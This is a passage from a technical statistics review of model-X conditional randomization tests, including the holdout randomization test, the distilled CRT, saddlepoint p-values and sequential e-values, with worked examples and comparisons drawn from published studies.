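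| Data set | Features | Relevant | Null tests | Power | Type I error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, few relevant features | 10 | 3 | 35 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Linear, all features relevant | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Weak signal | 5 | 2 | 15 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Many noise features | 20 | 2 | 90 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Correlated features | 5 | 1 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Friedman 1 | 10 | 5 | 25 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
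| Friedman 2 | 10 | 5 | 25 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Friedman 3 | 10 | 4 | 30 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Exclusive-or of two features | 5 | 2 | 15 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Threshold | 5 | 1 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Nonlinear with a near-copy | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The three Friedman data sets use nonlinear formulas with interactions. Over all the data sets, the error rates correspond to about 8 false rejections in 280 null tests (2.9%), below the 5% level.

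The rejection rate of 0.10 on correlated features is twice the level, but it comes from only 2 rejections in 20 tests. If the tests were independent, a valid procedure with an error rate of 5% would produce at least 2 rejections about 26% of the time, and a procedure with a true error rate of 20% would produce 2 or fewer about 21% of the time. So the result can't distinguish a good sampler from a bad one. Only one of the four null features in this data set is correlated with the relevant feature, so only five of the 20 tests cover the difficult case, and the table does not give their error rate separately.

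The two features in this case have a correlation of about 0.995, rather than the 0.7 or so that Salem gives, which makes the case harder than described. Salem constructs the second feature as X_2 = X_1 + 0.1 times standard normal noise, so the variance of X_2 is 1.01 and the correlation is 1/√1.01. A correlation of 0.7 would require noise about as large as X_1 itself.

The data set in the last row has the same pair of features, and the response is the sine of X_1 plus noise. Salem links the zero power to nonlinearity and interactions, but that formula has no interaction. A simpler explanation is that X_1 has only about 1% of its variance left once X_2 is known. It is harder to explain why the test found X_1 in all five runs on the linear data set, where just as little of its variance was left.

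Salem describes the p-values as "finite-sample valid", which would be correct if the draws came from the true conditional distribution. TabPFN only estimates that distribution, so the guarantee does not apply to the procedure as run. Salem acknowledges in the discussion of limitations that poor draws can distort the p-values, but identifies the sparse linear and Friedman 3 data sets as the ones with elevated error, although their rates in the table are 0.03 and 0.00. The results on eleven small synthetic data sets are somewhat encouraging for low-dimensional problems, but they provide little evidence about performance on hundreds of correlated genes.

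The computation required also limits the method to a modest number of features. TabPFN must predict the response again for every resample, so 20 features with B = 1,000 resamples for each feature take about 20,000 rounds of prediction.

### Why rows without a response help

The conditional distribution of X_j involves only the features, so rows without a response are as useful for estimating it as complete ones, and adding them can make the estimate much more accurate. Suppose there are 1,000 Gaussian features with known means, and the analyst regresses one on the other 999 by least squares, using N rows. The squared error of the estimated conditional mean is then, on average, 999/(N − 1,000) times the conditional variance, which the sampler is supposed to reproduce. With 1,200 rows the error is about five times that variance, and with 100,000 rows it is about 1% of it.

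The theory also calls for many rows. *Domain-Adapted Diffusion Models for Conditional Independence Testing* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a known bound on how much estimation error can raise the type I error. The increase is at most proportional to n times the average *total variation distance* between the true and estimated conditionals, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. For the bound to approach the nominal level, this distance must shrink faster than 1/n. Even simple models with a fixed number of parameters, fitted to N rows, typically have an error of order 1/√N, so N would have to grow faster than n². For n = 500, that suggests far more than 250,000 rows.

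This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and tests often do better than the bound. The flow matching guarantee is even further from practice. If the squared error of the trained network shrinks like 1/N, a typical rate for simple models, the theorem by Zhao and colleagues requires N much larger than n⁵, which is about 30 trillion rows for n = 500. It also requires far more than n⁴ sampling steps, while they use 15 to 50.

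Extra rows also let the analyst keep the labelled ones for testing. Both guarantees assume that the sampler is trained on different rows from those in the test. Without outside data, the setup that Yang and colleagues describe sets aside half of the study's sample to train the sampler.

Outside rows can bias the sampler if they come from a different population. Yang and colleagues train a diffusion model on the study's own rows and several outside sources, with a weight for each source. A larger weight reduces random error but adds bias if the source's conditional distribution differs from the study's, so they choose the weights to balance the two.

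The unlabelled data often contain a different proportion of patients than the study, but this can be harmless for null features. Candès and colleagues mention studies of a rare disease that recruit as many patients as healthy people. Unlabelled rows from the general population contain far fewer patients. But if the study selected people only by disease status, the conditional distribution of a null feature is the same among patients and healthy people, and therefore the same in the study as in the population. The draws are then right for every null feature, which is what the type I error depends on. This argument does not cover differences in ancestry or laboratory equipment between the sources.

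### Checking the sampler on held-out rows

A standard check of the sampler uses rows held out of training. For each row, the analyst computes u, the share of the predicted conditional distribution that lies below the real value of X_j. In the three-feature example above, the conditional mean was 0.7 and the standard deviation 0.69, so if the real X_1 is 1.4, u is about 0.84. If the sampler is right, the u values of different rows behave like independent uniform random numbers between 0 and 1.

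A histogram of these values can show what is wrong. If too many are near 0 and 1, the draws are too narrow, and if too many are near 0.5, the draws are too wide. If the values pile up towards one end, the draws are shifted. For genotypes and other discrete features, the analyst picks u at random within the range of cumulative probability that belongs to the observed value, which makes u uniform again. Tansey and colleagues report that flexible density models trained in the usual way tend to fail this check.

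The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the deviation as the largest gap, over all c, between c and the share of u values below c. At the 5% level, it flags a sampler when this gap exceeds about 0.14 with 100 held-out rows, or about 0.014 with 10,000. With 1,000 features, it will flag about 50 samplers even if all of them are perfectly accurate.

The u values can be uniform even when the sampler uses the other features incorrectly. A sampler that ignores them and draws from the overall distribution of X_j, which amounts to shuffling the column, passes this check perfectly. Smaller errors can pass too. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9 and n = 100, the correct conditional for the null feature X_1 had mean 0.9X_2 and variance 0.19. Suppose the sampler instead uses mean 0.8X_2 and variance 0.20, the kind of mistake a penalized regression makes when it shrinks a coefficient. The difference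 X_1 − 0.8X_2 is the sum of 0.1X_2 and the unpredictable part of X_1, so its variance is 0.01 + 0.19 = 0.20, the same as the sampler's. The u values are therefore exactly uniform, and more held-out rows would not reveal the error. But the resampled sums now have a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of about 6.3, so the observed sum of 93 is about two standard deviations above the mean, and the p-value drops from 0.31 to about 0.02.

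The analyst can catch this error by also comparing u with the other features, since a correct sampler makes them independent. The correlation between u and X_2 is about 0.22 here, compared with 0.88 for the sampler that ignores X_2. The smaller correlation is obvious with 1,000 held-out rows but only about two standard errors from zero with 100. With hundreds of other features and possible nonlinear relationships, a thorough comparison is about as difficult as the original problem of testing conditional independence.

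Geneticists can also hide some measured genotypes and see how often the model recovers them. Sesia and colleagues cite the success of such reconstructions as evidence that hidden Markov models fit. This mostly tests the model's best guess, but the CRT also samples less likely genotypes, and the model can give those the wrong probabilities even when its best guesses are usually right.

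## Testing features with a model that is trained only once

Even with a perfect sampler, the original CRT can be too slow to use, because the analyst refits a model for every resample. To select a single feature out of 500 at q = 0.1, BH requires a p-value of at most 0.1/500 = 0.0002, which takes at least 4,999 resamples. Testing all 500 features therefore takes about 2.5 million fits. Liu, Katsevich and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Powerful Conditional Randomization Testing via Distillation*, ran the test on 164 genes measured in 1,396 cases of breast cancer, and it took more than seven hours even with a lasso, which trains faster than many machine learning models.

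The *holdout randomization test* (HRT) is a CRT whose statistic is the error of a trained model on rows it has not seen, so the model needs to be fit only once. Tansey and colleagues circulated the test as a preprint in 2018. The journal version is *The holdout randomization test for feature selection in black box models* (Tansey, Veitch and colleagues, 2022).

### The steps

1. Split the n rows at random into a training set and a test set. Call the number of test rows h.
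2. Train any model that predicts the response, using only the training set.
3. Compute the model's average loss on the test set, such as its mean squared error. Call the result t.
4. For each test row, draw a new value of feature j from its conditional distribution. Put the new values in place of the real ones and compute the same model's average loss again.
5. Repeat step 4 until there are B resampled losses.
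6. Compute p = (1 + number of resampled losses at or below t) / (B + 1).

The analyst repeats steps 4 to 6 for every other feature, using the same model and t. For step 2, Tansey and colleagues allow the analyst to tune by cross-validation within the training set, average many models and add penalties, and they encourage building the most accurate model possible. The test uses only the model's predictions, so the model can be a black box.

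### Why one fit is enough

The HRT finishes fitting the model before the test begins. Given the training set, the trained model is fixed, and its average loss depends only on the test rows. The analyst therefore applies the same function to the real column and to every resample, as the validity proof requires, so the p-value is valid for any h.

As in any CRT, a bad model reduces the power but leaves the p-value valid. If a model predicts the same number for every row, its loss never changes, so every feature gets a p-value of 1. Any feature that a model ignores also gets a p-value of 1. If a model relies heavily on a null feature, its loss on the real values is still equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 losses.

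### Rows that the model has already seen

The p-value is not valid if the analyst trained the model on the test rows. In the earlier least-squares example, this mistake doubled the type I error from 5% to 10%, and a more flexible model can raise it much further. Suppose there are 100 rows and two independent features, of which only the second matters. The model predicts for each row the response of the nearest training row. Its error on the training rows is zero because each row is its own nearest row. Redrawing the first feature moves many rows closer to some other training row, so the error rises in practically every resample. The null feature then gets the smallest possible p-value, 1/(B + 1), in practically every data set.

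Smaller leaks cause the same problem. If an analyst trains 20 models and keeps the one with the lowest loss on the test set, that model partly fits the real values in those rows by chance. Tansey and colleagues assume that the scientist chooses the model without looking at the test set. An analyst who uses someone else's pretrained model needs to know that its training data did not include the test rows. Dropping features with low importance scores in the training set is safe, since those scores do not involve the test rows.

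### What the split costs

A short calculation shows what determines the power. Suppose the response rises by β for each unit of X_j, and the model's prediction rises by b. Let v be the variance that X_j still has once the other features are known. Let s² be the variance of what the rest of the model fails to predict, which includes both the noise in the response and the model's errors about other features. With squared error as the loss, redrawing X_j raises the expected loss by

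2bβv.

If the feature's effect is small, the resampled losses have a standard deviation of about

2|b|s√(v/h).

When b and β have the same sign, the loss on the real data is therefore, on average, about

|β|√(vh) / s

standard deviations below the mean of the resampled losses.

The coefficient b cancels out, so a penalized regression loses no power by shrinking a coefficient, as long as the coefficient stays nonzero and has the right sign. A more accurate model has a smaller s, which raises the power for every feature it uses. Power also depends on the square root of the number of test rows.

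Tansey and colleagues note that analysts usually keep only 10–20% of their data for testing. With 500 rows and a 20% test set, h is 100. Suppose a feature has |β|√v/s = 0.2 and the p-value cut-off is 0.008, which is the BH cut-off when it selects 40 of 500 features at q = 0.1. The real loss is on average two standard deviations below the mean, and the power is about 34%. With 250 test rows and an equally good model, the power would be about 77%. An even split is therefore better here unless training on fewer rows makes s² more than 2.5 times as large or makes the model drop the feature. In *Doubly robust and computationally efficient high-dimensional variable selection*, Chakraborty, Zhang and Katsevich (2024) trained on 35% of the breast cancer cases and tested on the other 65%.

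If a good model were trained on other data, all 500 rows could be used for testing and the power would be about 98%. Bates and colleagues did this for genetic trios, training the model on observational data and keeping the families for the test.

### Using every row

Without outside data, the analyst can use cross-validation. Tansey and colleagues divide the rows into, for example, five groups and train five models, each on four of the groups. Each model predicts the responses in the group left out of its training, and t is the average loss over all rows. To resample the loss, they redraw the feature in every row and evaluate the same five models again. This requires five fits instead of one, but Tansey and colleagues found much higher power with as few as five groups.

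The proof of validity no longer applies, because each row's real value of X_j helps train the four models that predict the other groups, while the redrawn values never train anything. The test is valid within each group, but the real column and the resamples are not exchangeable across all the rows. In simulations by Tansey and colleagues, the p-values were valid or even conservative. They suggest that the dependence may always make the test conservative, but they leave the proof to future work and call the method an approximate CRT. Liu and colleagues object that the method gives up the type I error guarantee, which is the main reason to run a CRT.

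Analysts can keep the guarantee by getting a p-value from each split and combining them with a rule that allows for any dependence. Dai, Shen and Pan (2022), in *Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner*, describe two such rules for a different test, which compares models trained with and without the feature. With U splits, the first rule multiplies the kth smallest p-value by U/k, for a k chosen in advance. Suppose five splits give p-values of 0.004, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.2. The combined p-value is 5 × 0.004 = 0.02 with k = 1 and 5/3 × 0.02 ≈ 0.033 with k = 3. The second rule, due to Hommel, takes the lowest result over all k and multiplies it by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 ≈ 2.28, which gives 0.046. Dai and colleagues report that combining splits makes the result more stable and often makes up for the lost power.

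Stability matters because a single random split can decide the outcome. Zhang and colleagues divided the same data in half at random 100 times, estimating the conditional distribution from one half and testing on the other. With the help of data from outside sources, their test rejected the null hypothesis in 87% of the splits, so an analyst with one split would have had about a one in eight chance of missing the association. The test missed the association more often when it used only the study's own rows, and adding the outside data reversed 91% of those misses.

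*Rank-transformed subsampling* (Guo and Shah, 2023) gives a more elaborate way to combine dependent results from many splits. It repeats the analysis on subsets of the data to learn how the combined statistic behaves. Chakraborty and colleagues consider it a valid remedy for this problem, but one that takes a lot of computation.

### Reusing predictions

The HRT still needs about 250 million predictions with 100 test rows, 500 features and B = 4,999. Tansey and colleagues reduce this number by using a table of precomputed losses, which works because the average loss is a sum over rows and each row's loss depends only on the value drawn for that row. For each feature, they choose a grid of S possible values, compute each test row's loss once at every grid value, and store the results in a table with h rows and S columns. To get a resampled loss, they pick a grid value for each row, with probabilities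 that approximate the conditional distribution, and average the stored losses. With S = 50, the 250 million predictions become 2.5 million.

Tansey and colleagues report that this makes the test 10 to 100 times faster when B is large. With cross-validation, the test takes between seconds and a few minutes on a laptop. Features with few possible values, such as genotypes, need no approximation, because the grid can include every value. The trick doesn't work for a measure of accuracy that is not a sum over rows, such as the area under the ROC curve, which depends on how the predictions rank the rows.

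For continuous features, the grid can disturb the test's symmetry because, in the preprint, t comes from the real values while the resampled losses come from grid values. Rounding the real values to the same grid would make the comparison exact if the analyst knows the conditional distribution. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, the 2022 version proves validity in that case. They left the grid version out of their comparisons because, with estimated distributions, it may be invalid or depend on how fine the grid is. It also needs more memory.

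### The benchmark

Shuffling gave an FDR of nearly 80%, against a target of 10%, on simulated data from a benchmark of 100 data sets. In each data set, 40 of the 500 features affected the response, half linearly and half through a curve that flattens out at both ends. An earlier version with only four relevant features was too easy, with power near 100% and almost no false discoveries.

Tansey and colleagues first used a neural network with two hidden layers to predict the response. Five-fold cross-validation gave higher and less variable power than a single split with 100 test rows.

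They then ran the cross-validated version with nine kinds of model, including ordinary least squares, the lasso, the elastic net, a support vector machine and a random forest. Power generally rose with predictive accuracy, both across kinds of model and across data sets for the same kind of model, as expected from the formula for s. The lasso had the highest power, about 45%, although half of the relevant features had nonlinear effects.

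Random forests had low power on every data set, and their accuracy does not explain it. Tansey and colleagues suggest that this is because a tree's prediction changes only when a feature crosses one of the tree's thresholds, so a redrawn value close to the real one may leave the prediction unchanged. The losses then tie, and ties raise the p-value. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and the redrawn values in this benchmark were not especially close, typically differing from the real ones by one standard deviation of the feature. With only 20 trees, few splits involve any given feature, which may matter more. Tansey and colleagues suggest using more trees, which would help in either case.

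Knockoffs, which use a single synthetic copy of all the features, had a power of about 15% with a lasso, only a third of the HRT's. To find out why, Tansey and colleagues built a hybrid that redrew each feature once, recorded how much the held-out error rose, and applied the knockoff selection rule to these increases. The hybrid had similar power to the HRT, so most of the gap seems to come from using held-out error rather than the size of lasso coefficients as the statistic. The hybrid is not a usable method, because its FDR exceeded the target with some models. Its power is also slightly overstated, since selecting too many features usually catches more relevant ones.

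These results come from one simulated design and from models from 2018, mostly with the default settings of a standard software package. The ranking of the models may not hold for newer ones such as TabPFN, which Salem used in a test of the same kind. The comparison with knockoffs also used the cross-validated version, which has no proof.

### Later comparisons

Later studies mostly compared the HRT with tests that use every row, and the HRT usually had less power. Liu and colleagues compared it with their distilled CRT. For each feature X_j, the distilled CRT regresses the response on the other features once, then tests whether X_j explains what is left over. In simulations with up to 1,400 samples and 3,200 features, it had consistently higher power than the HRT, by up to about 50 percentage points. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the HRT's data splitting.

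The breast cancer data gave a similar but smaller difference. Liu and colleagues ran each method 300 times at a target FDR of 10%:

| Method | Average time (minutes) | Genes selected |
|---|---|---|
| Original CRT with a lasso | 443.3 | 3 in most runs |
| HRT | 3.1 | 3 in most runs |
| Distilled CRT | 0.8 | 5 in most runs |
| Knockoffs | 0.3 | none in about 45% of runs, 10 or more in the rest |

The HRT selected about as many genes as the original CRT in less than a hundredth of the time. Nobody knows which genes matter for the stage of the cancer, so the extra genes the distilled test selected don't prove that it has higher power.

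*Semi-knockoffs*, the newest direct comparison, also found the HRT noticeably less powerful than methods that do not split the data, in simulations with 300 samples and 50 features using gradient-boosted trees. The trees explained 91% of the variance when trained on all the rows and 88.6% when trained on only part of them. By the formula above, a drop of that size would bring the real loss only about 11% closer to the mean of the resampled losses, so most of the lost power probably came from having fewer test rows. The paper's method avoids the split by comparing the model's loss on two redrawn versions of the feature, one drawn given the other features and the other drawn given the other features and the response. If the feature is null, both versions have the same distribution, so the test can use the same rows the model was trained on.

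*Testing independence and conditional independence in high dimensions via coordinatewise Gaussianization* (2025) compares another conditional independence test with and without splitting the data. With 100 samples, splitting controlled the type I error better but reduced power. With larger samples, the power was comparable.

In large samples, the many redraws may also be unnecessary. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that the HRT almost always makes the same decision as a test that uses a normal approximation instead of many redraws, under certain conditions, including that the model and the conditional distributions are accurate enough. Their test, tower PCM, uses redraws only to compute the model's average prediction when X_j is unknown, and 25 per feature were enough. In simulations with up to 70 features, the two tests had nearly the same power. With 200 features, the HRT used 20,000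 redraws per feature, and tower PCM was more than 130 times faster. On the breast cancer data, with a more flexible model than the lasso, the HRT took 386 minutes and selected three genes, while tower PCM took 8 minutes and selected the same three and one more. Chakraborty and colleagues still recommend the HRT for small samples because it does not rely on a normal approximation.

*AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2026) also uses a single trained model and held-out rows, but it needs no sampling. It replaces the feature's value in each test row with a constant, such as its average in the training set, and tests whether this raises the loss in more than half of the rows. This takes much less computation, but it tests whether the model benefits from the feature, so it can select a null feature. For example, the earlier model predicts 0.2X_1 + 0.8X_2 when only X_2 matters and the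 two features have a correlation of 0.9. Setting X_1 to its average raises the loss in about 52.5% of rows, because X_1 partly makes up for the model's low weight on X_2. With a few thousand test rows, the test would usually select X_1, while the HRT with the correct conditional distribution would select it no more often than the chosen level.

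## Choosing a test statistic for more power or less computing

The CRT is also valid with test statistics other than held-out error, so the analyst can choose one based on its power and computing time.

### The most powerful statistic

Katsevich and Ramdas (2020), in *On the power of conditional independence testing under model-X*, worked out which statistic has the highest power against a fixed alternative, meaning one complete description of how the response depends on the features. They first show that a test that is valid whatever the distribution of the response must also be valid when Y and X_-j are held fixed. The null hypothesis then leaves only one possible distribution for the column X_j, which the analyst knows. For a choice between two known distributions, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result, says that the best test ranks columns by how much more probable they are under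 the alternative than under the null. By Bayes' rule, this ratio is

f(X_j | Y, X_-j) / f(X_j | X_-j) = f(Y | X) / f(Y | X_-j).

The denominator on the right-hand side does not involve X_j, so it is the same for the real column and every resample. The best statistic is therefore the likelihood, the product of f(Y | X) over all samples. If the noise is Gaussian with constant variance, this is equivalent to ranking columns by the squared error of the true model.

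The true model is unknown in practice, but the result suggests using a model that predicts the whole distribution of the response well, with a likelihood-based loss to measure its fit. A test based on such a model could detect a feature that affects only the spread of the response, which a test based on squared error can miss. Katsevich and Ramdas note that the result supports using losses rather than coefficient sizes, but that it remained unclear which gives more power in practice.

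They also calculated how much a bad model reduces power. Suppose the response is βX_j plus some function of the other features plus Gaussian noise, and the analyst estimates that function on separate data. For small effects and large samples, they prove that the power formula given earlier for the HRT holds, with s² equal to the noise variance plus the mean squared error of the estimated function. If that error is half the noise variance, the test loses as much power as it would from discarding a third of the samples. With a bad model, the power still approaches 100% as n grows.

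### Distillation

The distilled CRT of Liu and colleagues needs one model fit per feature instead of one per resample. For feature j, it works as follows:

1. Regress Y on X_-j with any method, and keep the residuals r.
2. Use the conditional distribution to compute the mean μ of X_j in each row.
3. Multiply r by X_j − μ in each row, add up the products, and divide the absolute value of the sum by the sum of (X_j − μ)².
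4. For each resample, repeat only step 3.

Step 1 does not involve X_j, so its result is the same for every resample. With 500 features and B = 4,999, the distilled CRT takes 500 fits instead of 2.5 million. In simulations with 300 samples and 300 features, Liu and colleagues found it about 500 times faster than the original CRT with a lasso. Because step 1 leaves out X_j, the analyst can also use every row for both fitting and testing, and can try several regressions in that step and keep whichever seems best.

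Regressing Y on the other features first removes only the part of the effect of X_j that those features can also explain, and that part is no evidence about X_j. In the earlier example, where two features have a correlation of 0.9, the response is X_1 + X_2 plus noise, and n = 100, the sum of X_1Y was on average about two standard deviations above the mean of its resamples. After distillation, the residuals have a variance of 1.19, compared with 4.8 for the response. The sum is still 19 above the mean of its resamples on average, but their standard deviation falls from about 9.5 to 4.8, so the sum is now about four standard deviations above the mean.

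Katsevich and Ramdas independently developed nearly the same test in *The leave-one-covariate-out conditional randomization test* (2020), and the two teams later merged their papers. Katsevich and Ramdas's version uses the squared error that remains after adding X_j − μ to the model. With Gaussian features, this is equivalent to testing the correlation between the two sets of residuals. In simulations with 200 samples and 1,000 features, its power was close to that of the full CRT. The HRT had less power, sometimes even when given the true coefficients. With the true coefficients there was no modelling error, so the loss of power came from testing on only half the rows.

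Distillation does not always increase power. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, the original CRT had more power than the distilled CRT when the relevant features were evenly spaced among the null ones, and less when they were next to each other. Liu and colleagues suspect that this difference arises because the lasso coefficient is often exactly zero and its null distribution may not be centred on zero.

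The analyst can reduce the remaining m fits further. If a lasso on all the features gives X_j a coefficient of zero, dropping X_j leaves the other coefficients unchanged, so the analyst can reuse the same fit. This also works when cross-validation sets the penalty, if it uses a suitable stopping rule and X_j also had a zero coefficient in the cross-validation fits. Alternatively, the analyst can run a quick screen on all the data and assign a p-value of 1 to every feature that fails it. The screen uses the real column, which normally breaks the symmetry, but the p-values remain valid because the screen can only raise them. With 800 samples and 800 features, screening made the test about five times faster with no visible loss of power.

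Distillation still assumes that the conditional distribution is known, but it tolerates some error in that distribution if the model of the response is accurate. This property is called double robustness.

### Effects that a residual product misses

The statistic in step 3 detects a feature only if, averaged over all samples, the residual of Y tends to rise or fall with X_j. Liu and colleagues give an example in which it does not. Let X_1, X_2 and X_3 be independent standard normal features, let X_j be X_1 plus standard normal noise ε, and let

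Y = X_2 + X_jX_3 + noise.

The best prediction of Y without X_j is X_2 + X_1X_3, which leaves a residual of εX_3 plus noise. Multiplying this by X_j − μ = ε gives ε²X_3 plus a term that averages zero. The first term has the same sign as X_3, so it also averages zero across positive and negative values of X_3. The test therefore has almost no power, however large the sample.

One version of the distilled CRT lets X_j interact with a few of the other features, those with the largest lasso coefficients. It regresses the residual on X_j − μ and on the product of X_j − μ with each of the k features kept. The statistic is the squared coefficient of X_j − μ plus the average of the k squared interaction coefficients. By default, k is 2 log m, rounded up. When X_j interacted with features that had strong effects of their own, this version had up to about 25 percentage points more power than the plain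 distilled CRT, but it had slightly less power when there were no interactions.

The remedy depends on the interacting feature having an effect of its own. X_3 has none in the example, so a lasso would be unlikely to keep it. With only three other features, the default k keeps all of them and the test can find the interaction, but with hundreds of features the test would probably miss it. A model that can represent interactions may help. In a highly nonlinear simulation, Liu and colleagues replaced the lasso with a random forest and raised power by up to about 50 percentage points.

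Chakraborty and colleagues proposed tower PCM as a faster substitute for the HRT. In the example, it replaces X_j − μ with the difference between a trained model's prediction and its average prediction when X_j is unknown. If the model has learned the correct formula, this difference is εX_3. Multiplying it by the residual gives ε²X_3², which averages 1, so positive and negative effects no longer cancel. In a simulation with effects that cancel in residual products, tower PCM and the HRT had much more power than a test based on those products, even though that test had access to the truth. Tower PCM has to train its model on rows that it does not use for testing.

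*Conditional Randomization Rank Test* (Zhong, Kuffner and Lahiri, 2021) avoids both the split and the repeated fits by scoring the real column and all B resamples together. For example, one can fit a single model with all B + 1 columns as inputs and use each column's importance as its score. The p-value is the share of columns that score at least as high as the real one. It is valid as long as reordering the columns reorders the scores in the same way. In a simulation with an interaction, this test had power comparable to the full CRT and took far less time. However, the paper suggests B = 100, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. With 500 features and q = 0.1, BH could then select features only if it selected at least 50. Thousands of resamples would solve this but would add thousands of inputs to the model.

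A relevant feature can also put the real statistic in the middle of the resampled ones instead of near the top, so the usual p-value isn't small. *Pearson Chi-squared Conditional Randomization Test* (2021) proposes a chi-squared version of the test for this case.

### P-values without resampling

With a simple enough statistic, the analyst can calculate the p-value directly. Suppose X_j is Gaussian given the other features, with variance v. If Y and X_-j are held fixed, the sum of r(X_j − μ) is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian variables, so it is Gaussian with mean zero and variance v times the sum of r². The two-sided p-value is

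p = 2 × [1 − Φ(|sum of r(X_j − μ)| / √(v × sum of r²))],

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This is the p-value that resampling would approach as B grows. A sum four standard deviations from zero gives p ≈ 0.00006, which would take about 16,000 resamples to reach. Liu and colleagues found that the direct calculation made the plain distilled CRT 2.5 times faster and the interaction version 11 times faster, with 800 samples and 800 features.

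Katsevich and Ramdas show that, in large samples, a similar normal approximation needs only the mean and variance of X_j given the other features, not its whole distribution. The approximation can be poor for features that are rarely nonzero, such as uncommon mutations. Liu and colleagues suggest transforming such features to Gaussian ones, which requires adding random noise. With binary features, this reduced power by up to about 40 percentage points.

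The *saddlepoint approximation* is a more accurate way to calculate the tail of a weighted sum, and the spaCRT is a distilled CRT that uses it in place of resampling. Let S be the sum of r(X_j − μ) and let K(t) be the logarithm of the average of e^(tS) over the conditional distribution, with Y and X_-j held fixed. Because the rows are independent, K is a sum of one simple term per row. The analyst finds the t at which the slope K′(t) equals the observed sum s. If S takes only whole-number values, the one-sided p-value is then approximately

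1 − Φ(w) + φ(w)(1/u − 1/w), with w = √(2(ts − K(t))) and u = (1 − e^(−t))√K″(t),

where φ is the standard normal density. A slightly different u applies to continuous sums.

For example, suppose each of 500 samples has a mutation with probability 0.01, whatever its other features are. The residual r is +1 in half the samples and −1 in the other half, and the observed sum is 9.

| Method | One-sided p-value |
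|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 0.000153 |
| Saddlepoint approximation | 0.000153 |
| Normal approximation | 0.000026 |

The normal approximation makes the p-value about six times too small, enough to cause false discoveries among thousands of rare mutations. With B = 99,999, only about 15 resamples would reach the observed sum, so the resampling p-value would have a relative error of about 26%. The saddlepoint method works only when the statistic is a plain weighted sum and K is easy to compute for the conditional distribution. It is less reliable when a few rows dominate the sum.

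### Training a model for the test

The HRT normally uses a model trained to predict as accurately as possible. Shaer and Romano (2022), in *Learning to Increase the Power of Conditional Randomization Tests*, point out that the most accurate model may not give the most powerful test. A model may rely on null features correlated with relevant ones, and its error then rises only slightly when the analyst redraws a relevant feature.

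They change the training so that redrawing a feature raises the error as much as possible. Let z be the model's squared error on the training rows and let z̃_j be its error on the same rows with feature j redrawn. The training minimizes

(1 − λ) × (usual training objective) + λ × (average over features of σ(z − z̃_j)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two goals. Each training step uses a random subset of the features to save time.

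Since nobody knows which features are relevant, the second term rewards the model for relying on null features too. The test remains valid because the model was not trained on the test rows, where the expected rise in error for a null feature is zero. The method still needs a data split, and it needs the conditional distributions for training as well as testing. When the signal was weak, Shaer and Romano found relative improvements in power of more than 90%, which would, for example, raise a power of 10% to more than 19%.

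In a linear model, a larger coefficient alone should not increase the HRT's power much, because the size of the coefficient cancels out of the power for small effects. The gains with the lasso and elastic net may therefore come mostly from keeping relevant features that ordinary training would have dropped.

### Avoiding the data split with any model

The distilled CRT uses every row, but its final step is a simple comparison of residuals. The test in *Semi-knockoffs* also uses every row but works with any trained model, because it compares the model's losses on two redrawn versions of the feature. To make them, the analyst regresses X_j once on the other features and once on the other features and the response, then shuffles each regression's residuals and adds them to its predictions. If the feature is null, the two versions have the same distribution. The analyst compares the two losses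 in each row with a Wilcoxon test for paired data.

The comparison does not need realistic copies of the feature, because both columns share the same flaws. For continuous features, the analyst therefore needs only the two conditional means. The proof assumes that these means are known exactly, and the argument that the test remains valid when they are estimated is partly conjecture. Because the second regression includes the response, the analyst must also model a relationship that the model-X approach usually avoids, although this regression needs to be accurate only for null features.

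The test avoids nearly all the resampling. In simulations with 300 samples and 50 features, using five shuffles instead of one clearly increased its power. With 400 features and a lasso for every regression, the distilled CRT and knockoffs no longer controlled their errors, while Semi-knockoffs and the HRT still did.

In another simulation, the response depended on one feature that had a noisy copy among the null features. Semi-knockoffs with five shuffles had the highest power, and the distilled CRT had low power. The distilled CRT probably lost power because the regression in step 1 used a flexible model that overfitted, so its residuals no longer reflected the true ones. Cross-validated predictions of Y from X_-j would address this and keep the p-value valid, because they do not involve X_j. *Semi-knockoffs* instead attributes the low power to distillation removing most of the relevant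 feature's signal. But the noisy copy left about 18% of the feature's variance unexplained, and with an accurate regression in step 1 the distilled statistic would have been about ten standard deviations from zero.

### Betting on each new sample

All these tests assume that the analyst fixes the sample size n in advance. Someone who gets a p-value of 0.06, collects more data and tests again will make type I errors more often than the stated rate. *E-values* allow an analyst to check the evidence after every sample. An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1.

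An e-value is like the payoff from a one-dollar bet whose odds are fair or worse if the feature is null. An analyst who starts with one dollar and bets everything on each new sample has the product of the e-values. If the feature is null, the probability that this product ever reaches 1/a is at most a. The analyst can therefore stop and reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level as soon as the product reaches 20, or continue until the data run out.

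Reyero-Lobo, Meziu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models*, compare two ways to construct such bets. The *model-X e-value* for one sample is

E = f(Y | X_j, X_-j) / (average of f(Y | X_j, X_-j) over redraws of X_j),

where f is a model's probability or density for the observed response. If the feature is null, the real X_j has the same distribution as the redraws, even when Y is known, so E averages exactly 1. This is true for any f, including a bad one.

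Suppose a patient has a mutation with probability 0.5 given the other features, and the model predicts a 0.8 probability of response with the mutation and 0.4 without it.

| Patient | Model-X e-value |
|---|---|
| Mutation, responds | 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.33 |
| No mutation, responds | 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67 |
| Mutation, does not respond | 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.50 |
| No mutation, does not respond | 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.50 |

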